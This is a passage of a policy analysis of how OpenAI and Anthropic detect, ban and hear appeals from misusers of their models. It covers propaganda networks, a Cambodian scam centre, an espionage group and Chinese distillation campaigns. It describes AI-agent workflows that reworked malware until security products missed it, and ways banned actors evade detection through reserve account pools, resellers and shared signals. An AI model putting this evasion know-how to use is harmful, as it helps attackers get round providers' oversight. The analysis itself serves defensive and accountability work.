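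OpenAI could trace much of this work by searching for the bylines, without relying on the users' boasts. Its count of almost 100 articles includes some republished copies. One of the supposed authors, Ervin B. Hoskins, described himself as an American freelance writer. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* reports that X's transparency information showed his account connecting through an app from West Asia, and that Instagram's placed his account in Iran. An editor who checked this information might have become suspicious before OpenAI did.

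OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, but it could not identify the firm, so the client also remained unknown.

OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*, the comments only Category 2. The comments typically drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many from the operation's own accounts. Like the Russians, these users wrote internal reports, and they used a misleading calculation that made their social media work look more effective.

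The Category 4 rating covers very different outlets. NBC News counted at least 21 articles under four of the names in Middle East Monitor, a British publication. The American site Daily Kos carried a persona's posts only in its community section, where anyone can sign up and publish without prior staff review, so publishing there is more like posting on a social network than persuading an editor. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, though a follower count doesn't show how many people read an article.

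Linvill thought that AI helped the Iranians write English that legitimate outlets would publish, and that a similar operation would have found this much harder a few years earlier. If he is right, losing ChatGPT would disrupt this operation's public work more than Dark Clark's. But the ban had no effect on articles already in circulation, and the persona's posts were still on Daily Kos when NPR reported on the case.

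### A scam centre in Cambodia

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, published on 31 July 2026, begins with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI does not explain what the lead contained. WhatsApp carries the scammer's conversation with the target, while OpenAI may see the scammer prepare for it. A message in a translation request can look like ordinary flirtation until a messaging service connects it with a complaint about stolen money.

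The users ran several kinds of fraud at once. Some posed as romantic partners, gained a target's trust, and then introduced fake investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others offered bonuses and winnings on fake gambling platforms. Still others impersonated the police and told people to pay fines for serious crimes. The users had ChatGPT create the personas, translate messages, write replies and produce promotional material. They also generated images of forged passports, legal notices, share-purchase confirmations and gambling websites.

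OpenAI describes a common scam pattern in three steps. The scammer contacts someone (the "ping"), stirs up an emotion such as greed, affection or fear (the "zing"), and then asks for money (the "sting"). In this case the scammer might tell the target that a "risk-free" investment was available or that a bonus was about to expire, and then tell them to make a deposit and send a screenshot as proof.

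This pattern is useful for recognising a scam, but it is weak evidence that two scammers work together. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes the same three steps in fraud from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

The office work offers a better link between accounts. Some users drafted internal announcements, translated messages between staff, and kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments. Others advertised jobs as "chatters" in Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border that earlier public reporting had connected with scam compounds. If two accounts were used to handle announcements or debts for the same workforce, they would very probably belong to the same organisation, even if one was used to write love letters and the other to issue false fines. OpenAI does not say whether it found such overlaps. It concluded that the network very likely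 originated in Cambodia and was likely operating in or around Poipet, but did not name a criminal group.

It would often have been hard to identify a scammer from a single request. Most of the scammers' exchanges in the 2025 cases involved simple tasks such as translation. OpenAI also estimated at the time that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. Someone who pastes in a message about guaranteed returns may therefore be a worried target. The next request usually shows which, because a target asks whether the offer is genuine, while a scammer asks for a reply in the voice of the investment expert.

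Other requests are harder to explain innocently. In one of the 2025 cases, scammers invited people to a WhatsApp group where half a dozen accounts appeared to be discussing investments. The scammers had translated the entire discussion from Chinese in one block, including the expert's advice and the supposed investors' doubts. The same chat appeared on the phone of an OpenAI investigator whom the scammers had contacted by chance. Without that evidence, the request could also have come from a novelist translating a fictional group chat.

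By the time of the 2026 ban, the Cambodian network may have interacted with hundreds of targets. That estimate comes from the scammers' own messages, which also mention individual victims who lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify the losses. The true total could be higher or lower, because the scammers had reason to exaggerate to their bosses and some victims would never have appeared in a ChatGPT conversation.

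Some of the people using these accounts may also have been victims. Several conversations mentioned apparent detention, attempts to escape and the legal position of people whom traffickers had forced to commit fraud. OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances. Closing the accounts was still right, because the targets lose their money whether or not the worker acted freely. But an investigator should record that an account took part in a scam without labelling its user a criminal, especially if the file may go to the police or another company.

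OpenAI says it banned the accounts associated with the operation, without saying how many, and took steps to make it harder for the operators to return. It published several of the fake images but no list of phone numbers, websites or company names that the public could check.

### GTG-20006, an espionage group

Anthropic does not disclose how it first noticed GTG-20006, a group described in its September 2026 report. The group had automated much of its spying by building workflows, which are sequences of tasks that software passes to a model without a person typing each request. Claude helped it research targets, prepare phishing emails and the servers behind them, run commands inside victims' networks, and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The spies stepped in mainly to refine a workflow's instructions.

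One workflow monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware. If they had, AI agents modified it and tried again until the products no longer recognised it. Defenders normally slow a spying operation by detecting its tools, which forces the spies to spend time and money on new ones. Anthropic argues that automation can shift much of that burden back to the defenders. It also claims that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can respond, but the case study gives no timings that would test this.

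Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The count includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans or preliminary research, so it does not measure successful break-ins. Anthropic also says that the group scanned email and remote access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless Anthropic left some of the scanned organisations out of its list of targets, and it does not explain how it counted.

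Before the ban, the group took mail records from at least eight organisations through one platform and copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and used it to work out the product's design, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a technology authority in North Africa, along with registry data on over half a million companies.

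The group also compromised at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotel guests, then used that access to send malware to guests' devices. It took over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials and exported conversations while hiding the signs that someone had read them.

Requests to fix a program, configure a mail server or sort thousands of emails fall into the gray zone that Nimmo and colleagues describe. Commands that run inside a foreign ministry's network are much less ambiguous, and the stolen mail, malware repair and list of Ukrainian officials together make an innocent explanation unlikely.

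Outside reporting supports parts of what Anthropic reported. In July 2026 Microsoft published a study of the hotel Wi-Fi method, which it called CaptiveCrunch. The study makes it more credible that attackers used the method, but not necessarily that both companies observed the same group.

Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft uses that name for a group that the American and British governments connect with Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic also says one member was a Russian speaker whose methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage.

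Anthropic says it "disrupted" the activity but doesn't give a number of accounts. It also doesn't explain whether the group had opened its own accounts or was using stolen API keys, as other attackers in the same report did. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic suspended the spies' own accounts or had to cut off their access through someone else's.

### How long the activity ran

An outsider needs three dates to judge a provider's speed: when the misuse began, when the provider received its first lead, and when it imposed the ban. The first two show how long the misuse went undetected, and the last two show how long the provider took to investigate and decide. Public accounts do not give all three dates for any of these cases.

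For GTG-20006, Anthropic gives only the date range of its whole report, which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This operation could have begun before December. The case study gives only one duration, the "several days" the group spent taking apart the stolen drone software. The variety of the group's tools and victims suggests weeks or months of work, but the evidence does not support a more exact estimate. Anthropic published the month of detection and the length of its investigation for the November 2025 espionage case, so it can evidently share such details in some cases.

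OpenAI says only that it disrupted the Cambodian network "earlier this year", meaning in the first seven months of 2026, and it does not date WhatsApp's lead. The ban could therefore have followed the lead within a day, which would mean the partnership worked very well, or it could have taken two months, during which many people may have lost money.

The Dark Clark events with dates in press reports ran from March to May 2026, so the operation lasted at least about two months. OpenAI announced the bans about five months after the Peruvian hoax, but it may have imposed them well before then. The Bogus Bylines articles span a longer period, from July 2025 to October 2026, and the latest appeared no more than about a week before OpenAI's report. That operation therefore lasted about 15 months, although its users may not have had ChatGPT accounts for all of that time. The accounts may also have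 been closed before the October article appeared, since an editor may publish a submission weeks after receiving it.

A provider's records may also be incomplete. In Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), Nimmo said that investigators get "just a glimpse" of what an actor does with one model when the actor uses several. By the time OpenAI or Anthropic can find a first suspicious request, the actor may have already made many others elsewhere.

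Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic rates its cases on the points in the table below, so the entries are inferences from the published facts.

| | Dark Clark | Cambodian scam centre | GTG-20006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Slow for the think tank, but possibly hours for a fake recording during a crisis | Potentially hours for a false police fine, often longer for romance and investment fraud | Potentially hours once the group is inside a network |
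| Ambiguity of a single request | High for office reports and translation, lower for forged documents | High for translation, low for forged passports and police notices | High for program repairs, low for commands inside a victim's network |
| Usefulness of outside leads | High for checking the users' boasts against news reports; the source of the first lead is not public | High, since WhatsApp's lead started the investigation | Moderate for confirming methods and identity; the source of the first lead is not public |
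| What a ban could still prevent | New forgeries and easier paperwork, but not the staff's research or stories already in the news | Help with messages to new targets, but not losses already suffered | Further automated work through Claude, but not the use of stolen data or of access the group still holds |

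## Giving notice and hearing appeals

A provider that closes accounts in bulk, or closes an account because it is linked to others, will sometimes lock out a person who did nothing wrong. In practice, that person's recourse is to appeal to the company that made the mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept appeals, but a user may have to write one without knowing what they supposedly did.

### The notice and the appeal form

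According to OpenAI's help page on account restrictions, the notice users receive contains the reason and the next steps. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may notify you with details and reasons", which leaves it free to give none.

The notice also contains an appeal link. A user who receives separate notices about a suspension and another action must use the link in the notice for the decision they want OpenAI to review. Someone who can't open the email can use a web form to contest a warning or a permanent closure, and someone who never received an email has to contact support. OpenAI asks for the user and organisation IDs, an explanation of the activity, the dates of any suspected break-in and the steps the user has taken since. It warns that a review may not restore the account and that OpenAI may act against people who misuse the complaints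 process.

To appeal a ban by Anthropic, the user signs in to Claude with the banned account and fills in a form, so the form is little help to an owner locked out by a thief. If an organisation is on hold, a member who can still log in clicks "Request a review". An API customer disputes a warning by email. These warnings reflect all the traffic through the account, so the customer will usually have to search its own logs before it can write anything useful.

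The end users of an operator's product have no account with the provider, so these forms aren't designed for them. They have to ask the operator, which may be unable to help because OpenAI cannot currently unblock a safety identifier.

Banned users of Anthropic's individual plans can still log in to export their data or delete their account, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. A user who plans to appeal should export any data first and delete the account only after the appeal, because the appeal form requires a login. OpenAI's page on closures doesn't mention a comparable export. It directs questions about refunds and cancellations during a suspension to support staff, separately from the appeal, so a customer may have to pursue two cases at once. Sungat described doing this in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, an unverified post on OpenAI's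 developer forum, saying that the appeal had not produced a specific violation and that a refund request for unused credits had gone to a billing specialist.

Neither company guarantees a quick answer. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* (2026) gives a target of ten business days (two weeks) for appeals, with more time for complex ones. OpenAI's suspensions for suspicious cyber activity apparently last seven days, so one could end before anyone reviewed the appeal. Anthropic gives no target and warns that replies are taking longer than normal.

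### Whether a person decides

OpenAI's clearest commitment to human review is in its report under EU law for 2024, where it wrote that a "human agent" reviews appeals against terminated accounts. It added that manual review typically found the violations that led to a termination, while an automated system tracked each account's history and sent warnings.

An earlier version of OpenAI's help page promised that "our team" would review an appeal and respond as promptly as possible. The current version omits that sentence. The omission doesn't show that software now decides appeals, but users can no longer tell from the page whether a person does. Anthropic writes that its Safeguards team "can further investigate" a ban, which doesn't establish whether a person reads every appeal.

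Anthropic could probably afford to have someone read every appeal. It received 398,000 in the first half of 2026, or about 2,200 a day. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 46 people working eight hours every day. Ten minutes might be enough to check where a customer lives, but not to reconsider a cluster of accounts.

Several users of OpenAI's forum believe that nobody read their appeals, though their reports are unverified. In *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?*, Vetalsmirnov claimed that OpenAI closed an API account and a personal ChatGPT account, then rejected an appeal within seconds. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter reported receiving a rejection in the same words that other users had quoted. It also said that OpenAI would consider no further appeals in the case.

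A reply within seconds suggests automation. A standard reply is weaker evidence, because a person who has read a case carefully may still use a template. The people who post these complaints also have reason to leave out details that count against them. OpenAI's staff move such cases to private support, so the outcomes rarely become public.

In *Account Deactivated*, rvarella asked about a bug that had reportedly closed accounts and complained that OpenAI was rejecting the resulting appeals without explanation. A support reply confirmed that a "known issue" had caused some incorrect deactivations and said that OpenAI had resolved it. The claim about rejected appeals remains unverified, but if it is true, OpenAI upheld closures it had never intended.

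### Anthropic's figures on appeals

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child safety reports, but not for bans, appeals or overturns (appeals that end with the account restored). Anthropic publishes totals for all three. Its first report, from February 2025, covers the second half of 2024, and later reports followed in August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The percentages below are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

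| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per ban | Overturns per appeal | Overturns per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 3% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 11% | 0.37% |

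Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold, while overturns grew about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain why overturns grew faster. It may have made more mistakes, perhaps through one faulty detection rule that affected many people. Its reviewers may also have become more willing to restore accounts.

The figures may not count the same thing throughout. The two 2025 editions mention only violations of the usage policy, while those from 2026 add the terms of service and the region policy. If Anthropic widened the count along with the description, the later totals include kinds of ban that the earlier ones left out. Some of these added bans may be easier to contest, because a traveller whom Anthropic has wrongly placed in an unsupported country can produce a residence permit, whereas a person accused of writing malware has no document that proves otherwise.

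Timing also makes the rates less precise. An appeal filed in June may be decided in August, so the overturns counted in one period can come from appeals filed in the previous one. When providers are slow to reply, the latest total of appeals will include some that are still undecided.

### Why neither rate measures mistaken bans

The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that a provider bans, which differs from the share of bans that are wrong. If the provider in the earlier example had banned every account its first detector flagged, it would have banned 1% of legitimate accounts, and about 92% of its bans would have been wrong. Outsiders can't calculate Anthropic's false-positive rate because the company doesn't publish how many legitimate accounts it has, and the number of overturned bans doesn't show what share of its bans are wrong.

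Only 3.5% of the bans in the first half of 2026 led to an appeal. Many of the people who did not appeal presumably knew they had broken the rules, or had another account ready. But some honest users will have missed the email, lost their login, expected no answer or moved to a rival service.

Suspended users who appeal are not a random sample. A customer with two years of work in an account has more reason to appeal than someone who signed up yesterday, so appeals may contain an unusually large share of mistaken suspensions. But appealing takes little effort, and a scammer with 30 banned accounts can file 30 appeals.

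The 42,000 overturns count as mistakes only the bans that Anthropic itself reversed, and treat the other 11.36 million or so as correct. The opposite approach is to assume that all bans resembled the appealed ones. About 11% of them would then have been wrong, or roughly 1.2 million accounts. Everything between these figures depends on how often wrongly banned people appeal, which nobody has measured. If Anthropic's reviewers always decided correctly, the possibilities would include these:

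| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal | Wrongful bans implied | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84,000 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 3.5%, the same as for all bans | 1.2 million | 11% |
| 1% | 4.2 million | 37% |

The last row seems unlikely, but the published figures don't exclude it.

Reviewers also reject some appeals they should grant and grant some they should reject. Suppose they reject a third of the appeals from wrongly banned users and restore 2% of the accounts that deserved a ban. The 42,000 overturns would then imply that about 53,000 of the people who appealed had been wrongly banned. About 35,000 of them would have got their accounts back, and the other 7,000 restored accounts would belong to people who had broken the rules. An overturn can also follow a reasonable ban, for instance when a customer shows that a thief used its key and that the key has since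 been replaced. For these reasons, 42,000 isn't a secure minimum, and the 1.2 million figure depends on one convenient assumption.

Comparisons with other companies have the same problem. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard tallied reports from very large online platforms for the second half of 2025 and found that the platforms reversed their original decisions in 39% of the complaints they decided. Rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a self-graded error rate, but the differences probably depend at least as much on what each service removes and who complains as on how careful the service is. Anthropic's 11% therefore doesn't show that it makes fewer mistakes than a typical platform.

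### What a random audit would add

A provider could estimate the number of wrongful bans much better by investigating a random sample of all bans from scratch, whether or not anyone appealed. If it examined 2,000 of the 11.4 million bans and found that 60 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 3%, with a margin of sampling error of about 0.75 percentage points. That implies between 260,000 and 430,000 wrongful bans, which is far narrower than the range of 42,000 to 1.2 million.

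The auditors should not know what the first reviewer concluded. Two of them should judge each case separately, because frequent disagreement would show that the rule is unclear. They can't tell from the logs alone whether a security tester had a client's permission, so they would also need to contact some of the banned users and ask for evidence.

A simple random sample would consist largely of the most common kind of ban. It might include no operators' accounts, even though mistaken bans do the most damage there. The provider should therefore sample operators separately, and do the same for accounts it banned only because they were linked to others. If it also re-examines some decided appeals, it can estimate how often its appeal reviewers are wrong. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published an audit of this kind.

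### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online intermediaries, gives some suspended users rights that a provider can't remove by contract. The text from the Council of the EU (2022) contains four articles that matter here:

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Hosting services | Give a clear and specific statement of reasons no later than the start of the suspension |
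| 20 | Online platforms, except small firms | Accept free electronic complaints for at least six months, and don't leave the decision solely to automated means |
| 21 | Online platforms, except small firms | Engage with a certified outside body if the user takes the dispute there |
| 23 | Online platforms, except small firms | After a warning, suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, and stop processing complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones |

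Under Article 17, the statement must identify the facts the provider relied on, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and how the user can contest the decision. The duty doesn't apply when the provider has no contact details for the user, when an authority ordered the restriction, or when the material is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means spam. Article 17 has no similar exception for espionage or influence operations.

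Article 17 covers suspensions that a provider imposes because of information the user supplied. A suspension for requesting phishing messages seems to qualify, but a ban for being in an unsupported region or having a prohibited owner might not, since it is based on who the customer is.

An outside body under Article 21 normally has 90 days to decide, and up to 180 in highly complex disputes. The platform pays the body's fees if it loses. The user pays little or nothing. A user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless the body finds that the user acted in manifest bad faith. The decision doesn't bind either side, and the user can still go to court.

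Article 23 is closer to the thresholds discussed earlier. Before suspending someone, a platform must consider the number of illegal items, their share of everything the person provided, their gravity and, where possible, the person's intention. This protects a large customer from losing its account over the number of items alone. The required warning would be poorly suited to an intrusion in progress, but Articles 17 and 20 also refer to suspensions under a provider's own terms, so Article 23 doesn't appear to be the only lawful basis for suspension.

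### Which AI services the Act covers

Articles 20, 21 and 23 apply only if the service is an online platform. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2020) reproduces the definition of an online platform as a hosting service that stores information at a user's request and also disseminates it to the public, unless dissemination is only a minor feature of another service. Public developer forums and directories where people publish their own versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs, make information available to the public, but private conversations with a model don't.

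On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to receive that classification, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that can search the web (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). It designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms because their users spread third-party content to the public.

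The designation applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature averaged 185.6 million over the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include annual risk assessments and data access for approved researchers, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). But a search engine is not a platform under the Act, so the designation alone does not give a suspended ChatGPT user the right to an internal complaint or an outside review.

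Article 17 applies to private chats only if a chatbot is a hosting service. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued, before the designation, that ChatGPT's search function is one because it stores users' feedback to personalise its results. This is debatable because users don't obviously ask for that storage. Saved chat histories seem to be stronger evidence of hosting, because users expect to find them again.

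OpenAI doesn't rely on the narrowest reading of the EU Digital Services Act. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT itself as well as its search feature, GPTs, the developer forum and the first version of its video generator, Sora. The letter says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. It doesn't list the API, so an operator that loses API access may have to rely on its contract.

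The Act also requires providers to publish statistics on complaints and reversals, and indicators of how often their automated tools are wrong. In its answer on accuracy for 2024, OpenAI described how it trains and checks its human reviewers and reported a better score for its moderation software, but gave no error rate for terminated accounts. In the 2025 data, OpenAI records warnings under "suspension", so the number in that column is not the number of people who lost access.

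Anthropic calculated that Claude's average EU audience in the six months to October 2025 was well below 45 million, which kept it out of the largest category. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the aspects of Claude.ai that fall within the Act. The overview does not list these aspects. It confirms that Anthropic takes action against whole accounts and has its search provider block web addresses with illegal or prohibited content, but it gives no figures for suspensions, complaints or reversals. Anthropic puts its data in separate templates, but considers their format not always suitable for a service like Claude.

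Even with the data, nobody could use the report to check the figure of 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025. The report covers different months and only part of the service, and that figure also includes accounts outside the EU.

### Reasons that don't expose detection methods

Explaining a ban creates much the same conflict as publishing a threshold, because an explanation that helps an innocent user contest the ban can also help a malicious user avoid detection. The seriousness of the conflict depends on what the provider discloses.

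Stating the category of violation reveals little and can give a user enough to appeal. The recruiter's notice mentioned only "Cyber Abuse", but that was enough to suggest an explanation. The recruiter had been pasting in the CVs of candidates for offensive security jobs, which are full of attack techniques. If the account is accurate, a reviewer could have confirmed this in minutes. The notice in *Account Deactivated* (2026), another unverified post, reportedly referred only to activity that OpenAI's policies did not permit, which leaves a user able to do little more than deny everything.

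Naming only the category of violation is not enough for the victim of a stolen key. In the unverified *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a business says it used its API account for three small demonstrations on its website. It suspected that someone had obtained one of its keys, and OpenAI rejected its appeal. OpenAI's form asks for the dates of any suspected break-in, but a company that never noticed the break-in can't supply them. The provider can supply the dates and could also identify the key. A thief would learn almost nothing from this, since they already know which key they stole and when they used it.

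Quoting the offending prompts is riskier because an actor who sent similar requests from 30 accounts would learn which requests the provider had noticed. The provider could withhold the quotations until it has suspended all 30 accounts.

Notice is hardest to write when a provider bans an account only because of its links to other accounts. Telling the user that the account shared a payment card and a prompt template with a banned one would show someone misusing the service what to change, but withholding those details would leave an innocent colleague unable to explain that the office shares both. Article 17 gives providers some leeway, because the statement need only be as precise "as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". But the statement must still let the user contest the decision effectively, and a reference to "linked activity" alone would hardly do that.

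An independent reviewer could see the evidence that the user can't. The reviewer would examine the logs and the basis for the link in confidence, question the user, and publish or send only an outline of the reasons. Article 21 offers a model, since its bodies must be independent and expert, and their members' pay must not depend on the outcome. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one such body in Dublin, which accepts disputes about suspended accounts on six social media services but doesn't cover any AI provider.

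The centre ruled for users in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions, according to RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body*. Some of those users won by default because the platform had not sent the disputed content, as TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains. Default rulings give companies a reason to hand over evidence, but it would be reckless to restore access by default to an AI account suspected of computer intrusion. A refund would be a safer penalty for a provider that fails to cooperate.

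Outside review could not handle every case. About 356,000 of Anthropic's appeals in the first half of 2026 had not led to an overturn. If 1% of those went to an outside body, it would receive about 3,600 cases in six months. By comparison, Maynard counted 14,989 outside disputes for all the very large platforms combined in the second half of 2025. A provider could reserve outside review for operators, who have the most to lose, and for people banned only because of a link, who have the least chance to see the evidence.

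Ninety days would still be too long for a business that depends on the model. During the review, the provider could restore the account with its riskiest capabilities switched off, unless the evidence points to an attack in progress.

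## Keeping suspended actors from returning

After a provider bans an account, the person behind it can open another. Anthropic's usage policy forbids this, which lets the company close any new account it finds but doesn't stop people from creating one. Opening an account often takes little more than an email address and a way to pay. People can also buy access from resellers, who keep a stock of accounts and replace the ones that providers close. Even an individual acting alone can return, as the person behind the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, did with a second ChatGPT account.

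### Stop News, banned twice

In October 2024, OpenAI described a Russian influence operation that it named "Stop News". A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the company had again banned accounts linked to the operation. The returning users supplied text to the same websites OpenAI had described in 2024, which posed as news outlets in Africa and the UK. They also mixed propaganda with advertisements for Russian businesses, including unlicensed gambling. OpenAI had seen that mixture in 2024 too, and thought it consistent with a marketing company that ran influence operations for hire.

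Their methods had changed, though. In 2024 they had generated an unusual number of images, but now they rarely did. VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign influence operations, found that the operation's use of AI images had fallen sharply after OpenAI and Meta published reports on it. The users had switched to short videos. They used ChatGPT to turn long Russian texts into French video scripts, and sometimes to write prompts for another company's video model.

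A provider that looked only for the actors' old habit of making images would have missed their return. Their news sites were a better clue because they were harder to replace. An actor can change how it writes prompts in a minute, but building new sites takes much longer, and abandoning the old ones means losing any audience they have.

The operation had a small audience. Its main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts appeared to have more than four retweets. The operation continued after OpenAI exposed it, with its TikTok channel showing an AI-generated newsreader in January 2025. OpenAI doesn't say when the users regained access to ChatGPT or when it banned them again, so outsiders can't tell how long the first ban kept them out.

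### The account networks behind distillation

The largest published case of suspended accounts being replaced involves distillation, the training of one model on another model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Proxy services, which resell access to models, supplied the accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

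In its September 2026 report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies, including the original three. It gives totals for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges attributed | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in one pool, with a second in reserve |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
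| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

Alibaba's case is the clearest example of an actor replacing suspended accounts. According to Anthropic, when it banned the first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Closing a few hundred accounts would have reduced Alibaba's capacity without ending its access.

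The February bans don't seem to have kept the first three companies out either. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February, and in July it counted 80 times as many in two weeks. Moonshot's total rose from 3.4 million to 23 million. These comparisons are rough, because Anthropic doesn't say what period the February figures cover, and it may have become better at finding the accounts. It also says both companies passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, which may explain part of the growth.

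Some companies may not need accounts at all. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect such records. Banning accounts can prevent new conversations from being collected, but buyers still have the records they already bought.

Anthropic is accusing its competitors, and outsiders can't check its counts. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that the Chinese government called the accusations unfounded and that a Chinese regulator summoned all seven companies. It gives no reply from the companies. According to Just Security, an American law and policy site, OpenAI told a committee of Congress that employees of DeepSeek, one of the seven, had found ways around its access restrictions. This similar complaint makes Anthropic's general claim more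 plausible but doesn't confirm its figures.

### When a ban deters

A ban deters an actor from returning when a new account costs more than the actor expects to gain from it before the provider closes it. Let *c* be the cost of a working account, *v* the value the actor gets from it per day, and *t* the average number of days it lasts. Each account brings in *v* × *t*, so returning stops being worthwhile when

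*c* > *v* × *t*.

If the provider has the same chance of catching the account every day, *t* is 1 divided by that chance. A 10% daily chance gives an average of ten days.

In the invented examples below, a new account costs $5, and an identity check raises that to $8 because the actor has to pay someone to pass it.

| Actor and countermeasure | Cost of an account | Value per day | Days before the ban | Value per account | Worth returning? |
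|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer, no countermeasure | $5 | $2 | 10 | $20 | Yes |
| Spammer, identity check | $8 | $2 | 10 | $20 | Yes |
| Spammer, identity check and faster detection | $8 | $2 | 3 | $6 | No |
| Rival AI company, the same measures | $8 | $100 | 3 | $300 | Yes |
| Rival AI company, answers made less useful for training | $8 | $2 | 3 | $6 | No |

The identity check alone would not stop the spammer from returning, but it is needed even with faster detection, because three days of spam would still have covered the cost of a $5 account. Both measures together are far too weak to deter the rival company, which would gain $100 from each $8 account even if the provider caught it after one day.

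Banning a whole cluster also destroys whatever the accounts shared, such as servers or software. If rebuilding these costs $5,000, the ban adds $50 per account for an actor with 100 accounts, but only 50 cents for a reseller with 10,000. Cluster bans therefore deter small groups better than large resellers.

In the model, the actor weighs costs against results, but a contractor may have little reason to do so. The people behind Stop News may have kept returning because a client paid them, even if few people read their posts.

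Anthropic also tries to reduce *v*, the value of an account. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, which makes its transcripts less useful for training another model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to distil the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable because the model's safeguards degraded the results. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Making one model less valuable to an actor may therefore do little good if the provider leaves an easier one available.

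### Matching accounts and acting against resellers

A provider that matches a new account to a banned one can suspend it without waiting for the new account to build up its own record of misuse. Investigators can look for the same payment method, network equipment or habits. In the biology case that involved a reseller's relay, Anthropic traced the account's logins to proxies it had already seen in a banned network.

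As the Stop News case shows, features that are hard to change are the best for matching a new account to a suspended one. These features, such as a website or a social media brand, also tend to be the hardest for a provider to see because they exist outside its service. Providers can easily see network addresses, but unrelated people share them.

Acting against the reseller can remove many accounts at once. In the case of the deceptive dating apps, Anthropic banned the accounts held directly by employees of the company behind the apps and the disposable organisations through which the company had bought access. But the company relied on resellers, so it could presumably buy from another one. Anthropic has also strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it describes as the routes fraudsters exploit most. Genuine students, researchers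 and founders have to go through the same checks.

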